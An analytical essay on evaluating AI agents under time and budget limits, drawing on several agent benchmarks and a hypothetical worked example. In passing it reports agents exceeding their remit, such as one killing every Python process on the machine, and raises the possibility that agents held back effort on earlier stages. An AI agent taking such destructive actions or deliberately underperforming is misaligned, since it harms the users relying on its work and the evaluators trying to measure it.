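2. Vary the enforced and stated limits separately. If the score rises when only the enforced limit rises, cutoffs were lowering it. Next, set the enforced limit so high that no run reaches it, and compare two stated limits. Cutoffs can't explain a difference here, so the agent must be responding to its prompt. If only one of the prompts mentions a budget, however, the extra sentence may itself be the cause.

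3. To rule that out, replace the budget sentence with an unrelated one of the same length, as Nabi and colleagues did. It is safer to use several such placebos, because a single sentence can have an effect of its own. If the budget sentence does no better than the placebos, the agent may have ignored the budget or had no useful way to act on it.

4. Resume stopped runs with more budget. If a resumed run succeeds, the agent was able to do the task, so lack of ability can't explain the original failure. If it fails again, the agent may lack the ability, or it may need even more budget.

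5. Swap the model and the harness, one at a time, as *AgentTime* did. If the same model succeeds in another harness under the same limit, the limit was long enough for that model. A model and a harness can also work badly together when each works well with other partners.

6. Repeat the runs under identical conditions. This shows how much the scores vary by chance, and every earlier step needs it. Repetition won't reveal a fault that affects every run.

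The record in the first step has to identify which limit ended the run. Garikaparthi and colleagues write in their main text that one agent finished 5 of 10 sub-tasks before its time expired, but in an appendix that the same run used up its $10 budget in five hours. The usual time limit was 12 hours, so the money limit is the likelier cause. Doubling the time limit on the basis of the main text would probably have changed nothing.

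Resuming a run is also hard because the agent needs the same information it had when it stopped. For their own harness, Garikaparthi and colleagues saved the whole conversation and reloaded it. Claude Code's resume function didn't work reliably, so they pasted the earlier transcript into a new session, shortening it to 140,000 characters if necessary. After repeated connection failures, Codex sometimes opened a new session without reporting an error, which lost the context. A resumed agent may therefore fail because it has lost information, even if it has plenty of budget.

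### When the harness or chance looks like a budget effect

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover published machine learning findings, given only a research question. They scored the agents' conclusions with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both making correct claims and covering the published ones. Each agent attempted each task three times.

In the open-source harness OpenHands, GPT-5 exceeded a 60-minute budget on three of five tasks about neural networks. It also scored zero on three of the five, probably the ones that ran over. In Codex, at the medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 finished the same tasks in time.

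| Task | GPT-5 in OpenHands | o4-mini in OpenHands | GPT-5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether networks learn examples in the same order | 0 | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| How training objectives affect a network's final layers | 0 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| A method of mixing training images | 0 | 0 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 finished these tasks within an hour in Codex, and the smaller o4-mini scored well above zero on two of them in OpenHands, so the first column alone isn't enough to conclude that an hour is too short. The problem seems to lie in how GPT-5 and OpenHands worked together. Those runs might still have succeeded with more time, because a slow harness and a short limit can both contribute to the same failure.

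Chance can also produce what looks like a large budget effect. On a task about whether models notice that they are under evaluation, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. With three runs, that is possible only if two scored 100 and one scored 0. Suppose the agent really does score 100 two thirds of the time, whatever its budget. An evaluator who ran it once with a small budget and once with a large one would see the score rise from 0 to 100 with a probability of

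1/3 × 2/3 = 22%.

Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If a larger budget raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, an evaluator needs nearly 400 independent runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks at both budgets reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

### A worked example with 100 failed runs

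In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding agent 250 times. The prompt says the agent has two hours, and the harness enforces that limit. The agent succeeds in 150 runs and fails in 100. Of the failed runs, 50 end at the time limit, 45 end when the agent submits its work, and 5 crash.

An evaluator reads the logs and finds that in 10 of the 50 runs that reached the limit, the command line had stopped responding for most of the session. She groups these with the crashes as faults. That leaves 40 cutoffs without an obvious fault, 45 voluntary stops and 15 faults.

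She then picks 20 of the 40 cut-off runs at random, restores each to its final state, and gives the agent two more hours. Six of the 20 succeed. If the sample is representative, about 30% of the cut-off runs, or 12 of the 40, would have succeeded with the extra time.

The voluntary stops need a different test, because telling the agents to continue could show that they had stopped too early but not that the budget had made them stop. She therefore restores 20 of these runs to a point shortly before the agent decided to submit, and continues each one twice. One continuation gets a message that keeps the deadline at two hours, and the other gets a message of the same length that extends it to four. Two runs succeed with the two-hour deadline and five with the four-hour deadline.

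The continuations with the old deadline are the control, because an agent can make a different choice the second time even if nothing has changed. Only the difference of 15 percentage points between the two success rates measures the effect of the budget.

She repairs each of the 15 faults and restores the time lost to it. Nine of these runs then succeed, but she doesn't count them as failures fixed by a larger budget.

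| Type of failure | Failed runs | Runs tested | Succeeded with more budget | Succeeded in the control | Estimated number rescued by more budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 40 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Voluntary stop | 45 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Fault | 15 | 15 | not tested | not tested | not counted |

The control figure for cutoffs is zero because a run that gets no more time stays unfinished. In general, the estimated number of rescued runs is

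R = Σ N × (r − c),

where N is the number of failed runs in a group, r is the share that succeed with more budget, c is the share that succeed in the control, and the sum covers the groups. Here,

R = 40 × (0.30 − 0) + 45 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 18.75.

Two more hours would have turned about 19 of the 100 failures into successes. Counting every run that ended at the time limit would have attributed 50 failures to the budget. That count includes the 10 runs with a broken command line and about 28 that would still have failed after four hours. Some of those 28 agents may have been repeating a fix that could never work. The count leaves out the agents that submitted early because of the deadline.

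The estimate is rough. With 6 successes in 20, the 95% interval for cutoffs runs from about 15% to 52%, or 6 to 21 of the 40 runs. It is slightly narrower if we account for her having tested half of those runs. The evidence on voluntary stops is even weaker, because a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. She could improve both estimates by testing every run and continuing each one several times.

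The sample also has to be random. If she had resumed the 20 cut-off runs that looked closest to a solution, perhaps ten would have succeeded. Applying that 50% rate to all 40 would have greatly overstated how many could succeed with a larger budget.

### More time, a hint or a different harness

Garikaparthi and colleagues built their five tasks from papers presented at leading conferences in 2025. They removed the new method from each paper's code and left the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. Their main agent used GPT-5, a 2025 model, with limits of 12 hours and $10 for model calls. It ran three times on each task and beat the strongest older method in one of the 15 runs.

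The prompt included the time limit, but not the $10 limit, and an instruction to keep working until time ran out. The harness also reported the elapsed time after every five actions.

The team considered three explanations for the poor results: too little budget, not knowing what to try, and an inadequate harness. They tested the first by extending the best run on each task. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries, and most runs levelled off. This fits the original runs, where most of the gains came in the first nine hours.

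To test the second explanation, they gave the agent a short description of the removed method's main idea, without code or settings. In this table, a score of 1 equals the published method's result.

| Task | Average of three ordinary runs | Best ordinary run | Run with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
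| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The hinted run beat the average of the ordinary runs on three tasks, but it beat the best ordinary run on only one. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble carrying out an idea than finding one, because agents given a proven idea still didn't outperform the older methods. But in their detailed account of the image-class task, they call the lack of ideas the main obstacle. The results appear to come from one hinted run per task, which is too few to show which obstacle is greater.

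Money may have limited two runs that were given the hint, even if it didn't limit the ordinary runs. On the image-class task, the three ordinary runs spent between $1.14 and $2.63 on the main sub-task, while the hinted run used its entire $10 in five hours and still had unsolved technical problems. The hinted run on materials text spent $10 in 3.2 hours, which left too little for tuning. A larger budget might have helped only agents that already had a good idea.

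In the harness comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex ran in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, once per task, with limits of 24 hours and $20. Their average scores were 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.39 for the main agent. We can't tell whether the model, the harness or the budget caused these differences, because all three changed together.

A cleaner test kept GPT-5 and the team's own harness but added a tool for running jobs in parallel. The average fell to 0.13. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent started three jobs, took their empty logs to mean they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The tool let the agent do more in the same time, but the agent couldn't use it well.

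### Why extending only the best runs is a weak test

Three of the five extended runs had already reached at least 94% of the published method's score, and one of those had beaten it. These three had little room to improve, so the two weaker runs are a better test of whether an extension helps.

If the test had stopped after five hours, all three runs on the image-class task would have looked like failures. Until then, each had scored below 12% of the strongest older method's score. In the sixth hour, one agent fixed a numerical problem in its code, and its score jumped to 93%. The other two ended at 4% and 21%.

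The team then extended only the run that had already made its breakthrough, so we don't know whether either of the other agents would have found a similar fix with another 12 hours.

Choosing the best runs can also bias the result in the opposite direction. A run with working code has something to build on, while an agent with a broken approach may spend the 12 extra hours repairing it. The extension therefore doesn't measure the average effect of a larger budget, and its estimate could be too low or too high.

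Five runs would be too few to rule out a large budget effect, even if the team had chosen them at random. If more budget rescued a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no success in five would be (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%. Five failures are therefore compatible with a budget increase that would rescue nearly half of all runs.

The extension is still useful evidence against a simple version of the budget explanation. If the agents had been making steady progress when time ran out, at least some of the best runs should have kept improving. A stronger test would extend all 15 runs, or a random sample from each task, and report the scores before and after.

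### Faults that look like a shortage of time

Some agents lose their budget to mistakes or technical faults. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write software for experiments that use light to control neurons in fruit flies. The work had seven stages, from tracking the flies on video to testing whether their behaviour had changed. The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and both models in a third harness, Terminus-2.

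In four cases, an agent stopped a training job because it mistook CPU time for elapsed time. CPU time adds up the time each processor core spends working, so a job that keeps 32 cores busy for five minutes uses 160 minutes of CPU time. The agents overestimated how long their jobs had been running by a factor of 13 to 42.

Another agent stopped a training job after three passes through the data because it thought progress had levelled off. It switched to a method that did worse at first, but let that one continue. Both kinds of mistake can look like sensible planning under a tight deadline. An evaluator could test whether an agent misread the time by showing it the correct elapsed time without changing its budget. If the agent then lets the job finish, the misreading was the cause.

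In 5 of the 42 trials with Terminus-2, the command line temporarily stopped responding. The agents kept sending messages saying they were stuck, which used a lot of tokens. Under a token cap, a run like this could reach the cap and look like an ordinary cutoff.

In 2 of the 27 Claude Code trials, the agent accidentally ended its own session when it tried to stop other programs by name and its own process matched the name. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw an agent kill every Python program on the machine, including itself, while trying to clear up duplicate jobs. If the harness records only that the process ended with budget remaining, these runs look like voluntary stops.

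An agent can also waste time waiting. In another run by Garikaparthi and colleagues, Claude Code was monitoring a training job whose log stopped changing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the log at least six times. It noticed that the time of the last entry hadn't changed, but assumed the computer was delaying the output when in fact the job had crashed.

| What happened | What it can look like | Evidence of the real cause |
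|---|---|---|
| The agent mistook CPU time for elapsed time | The agent cut its work short to meet a deadline | The job's start time and the clock |
| The command line stopped responding | The agent needed more tokens | Repeated messages with no command output |
| The agent killed its own process | The agent chose to stop early | A kill command just before the session ended |
| The agent waited for a crashed job | The task needed more time | A log file that hadn't changed for hours |

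A larger budget might help some of these runs succeed, because an agent that loses eight hours could still finish with another eight. But fixing the fault would usually take fewer resources, and extra time wouldn't help an agent that never notices the crash.

### When agents do less on a longer job

The neuroscience agents also did simpler work when they had to complete all seven stages in one run. Claude Code trained its networks for fewer passes than when it worked on one stage alone, and Codex left out a technique for varying the training data that it had used in all of its single-stage runs. An agent might simplify its work in this way if it were dividing a limited budget among the seven stages.

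Horstmann and colleagues found where some of the failures arose by replacing the agents' intermediate results with correct ones. The table shows average scores on the final statistical test, where 1 is a pass.

| Agent | Full run | Correct fly tracking supplied | All earlier results supplied | Final stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Codex | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

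Most of the failure at the end of the full run therefore came from the earlier stages. Poor tracking alone doesn't explain it, since correcting the tracking barely raised the score. If the agents had mainly run out of budget before the last stage, correct inputs wouldn't have helped so much.

This test doesn't explain why the agents did worse work in those earlier stages. Horstmann and colleagues think the agents struggled to manage a long task and to find instructions in a long context. Nearly half of the model files the agents submitted in full runs broke format rules from the prompt. This supports that explanation, because following a format takes little extra time. But the team didn't vary the budget, so they can't rule out that the agents also held back effort to leave enough budget for later stages. Repeating the full run with different stated limits would help separate the two explanations.

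### What labels from logs can and can't show

Wang and colleagues sorted the errors in their agents' work into 16 categories. For each missing or incorrect conclusion, a language model read the log and proposed the error's type and the stage where it began. The researchers then reviewed the proposals. Four of the categories are easy to confuse with one another.

| Label | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
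| Laziness | The agent ran the experiment on very few samples | Execution |
| Premature termination | The agent wrote a plan or scripts but never ran the experiment | Execution |
| Endless loop | The agent kept trying to conclude, or kept starting unnecessary experiments | Execution |
| Timeout | The run exceeded a time limit | System |

Separating these causes helps because they call for different remedies. A longer limit may help after a timeout, but it won't make an agent run a script it has chosen not to run. "Premature termination" also has a much narrower meaning here than usual, since it wouldn't cover an agent that runs a full experiment but skips a valuable second one.

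Most errors by the four agents tested began in planning the research or drawing conclusions from the results. For example, an agent might use a different method from the original study or overlook a trend in its own data. Early stopping was therefore not the main problem on this benchmark, although most runs lasted less than an hour and the models were from 2025.

The labels describe what an agent did, which isn't always enough to identify the cause. On one task, agents had to test whether language models can correct their own answers, with a limit of 300 calls to each model. One agent used only 30 questions from each of three datasets. With three rounds of answers per question, that came to

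30 × 3 × 3 = 270 calls.

The agent had also tried 50 questions per dataset in a pilot, but noted that this went over the call limit. It was following the stated budget, though its sample size alone could make it look lazy. Raising the limit to 3,000 calls would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent constrained by the budget should then use more questions, while a lazy one probably wouldn't.

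### Long contexts, busy servers and faster machines

An agent's performance can decline during a long run because its context is filling up. While developing their harness, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5 remembered less and made up more details once the conversation passed 150,000 tokens, well below the 256,000-token maximum they give. They had the agent summarise its work at about 140,000 tokens. Summarising at 120,000 tokens happened too often and disrupted the work. These are observations from development, and they give no scores for each setting.

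A crowded context could help explain why the agents improved little after nine hours. To test this, an evaluator could resume some runs with the full conversation and others with only the files and a short summary, giving both groups the same extra time. If the second group did better, the old context was limiting the agents. If neither group improved, the agents probably lacked the ability or a better idea.

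Slow servers can use up a time limit too. Garikaparthi and colleagues subtracted the time their agents spent retrying after the model provider limited their requests. Without that correction, an agent running at a busy hour would have had less working time than one running at night. Barazandeh and colleagues sent many requests to one server at once and found that the effect can be large.

The machine that runs the agent's experiments matters for the same reason. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a processor with 80 GB of memory for tasks that need at most 12 GB. Citing earlier work, they argue that a more powerful machine speeds up experiments but wouldn't raise the scores significantly. That is plausible for agents that stop making progress before the time limit, but less so for agents that run out of time. In 12 hours, an agent can run four experiments that take three hours each, or eight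 if a faster machine halves the time per experiment.

A limit on tokens or turns avoids this problem, since running on a slower machine doesn't use more of either. But such a limit doesn't show how an agent would perform against a real deadline. Evaluators who need a time limit should therefore keep the hardware and server load constant, or record both for every run.

### What an evaluation should report

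Readers need enough detail to know what could have ended a run. Wang and colleagues write that they set no hard limit on running time, but also that some agents exceeded a 60-minute budget. It is unclear whether the harness ended those runs or the researchers only noted the overrun.

The exact wording shown to the agent also matters. Garikaparthi and colleagues print their full prompt, so readers can see that it told agents to use all the available time and didn't just set a maximum.

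For the invented coding agent, a useful report could look like this:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Enforced limits | 2 hours, excluding waits for the model provider, and 5 million tokens; the harness checks both between steps |
| Stated limit | "You have 2 hours to complete this task"; no countdown and no mention of tokens |
| Share of time used | Median of 36% in successful runs and 97% in failed runs |
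| Endings of failed runs | 50 at the time limit (10 after a fault), 45 by the agent's own submission, 5 crashes |
| Success rate by time | 22% at 30 minutes, 41% at 1 hour, 60% at 2 hours |
| Effect of resuming cutoffs | 6 of 20 randomly chosen runs succeeded with 2 more hours, which implies a success rate of about 65% at 4 hours |
| Repetition | 50 tasks with 5 runs each, on the same hardware and harness version |

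The 65% comes from adding the 12 rescued cutoffs to the 150 original successes and dividing by 250. It leaves out any gain from agents that would have planned longer work if the prompt had given them four hours from the start.

The success rates at 30 minutes and one hour also come from agents that expected to have two hours. To check them, an evaluator can give new runs a stated and enforced limit of 30 minutes and compare their success rate with the 22% on the curve.
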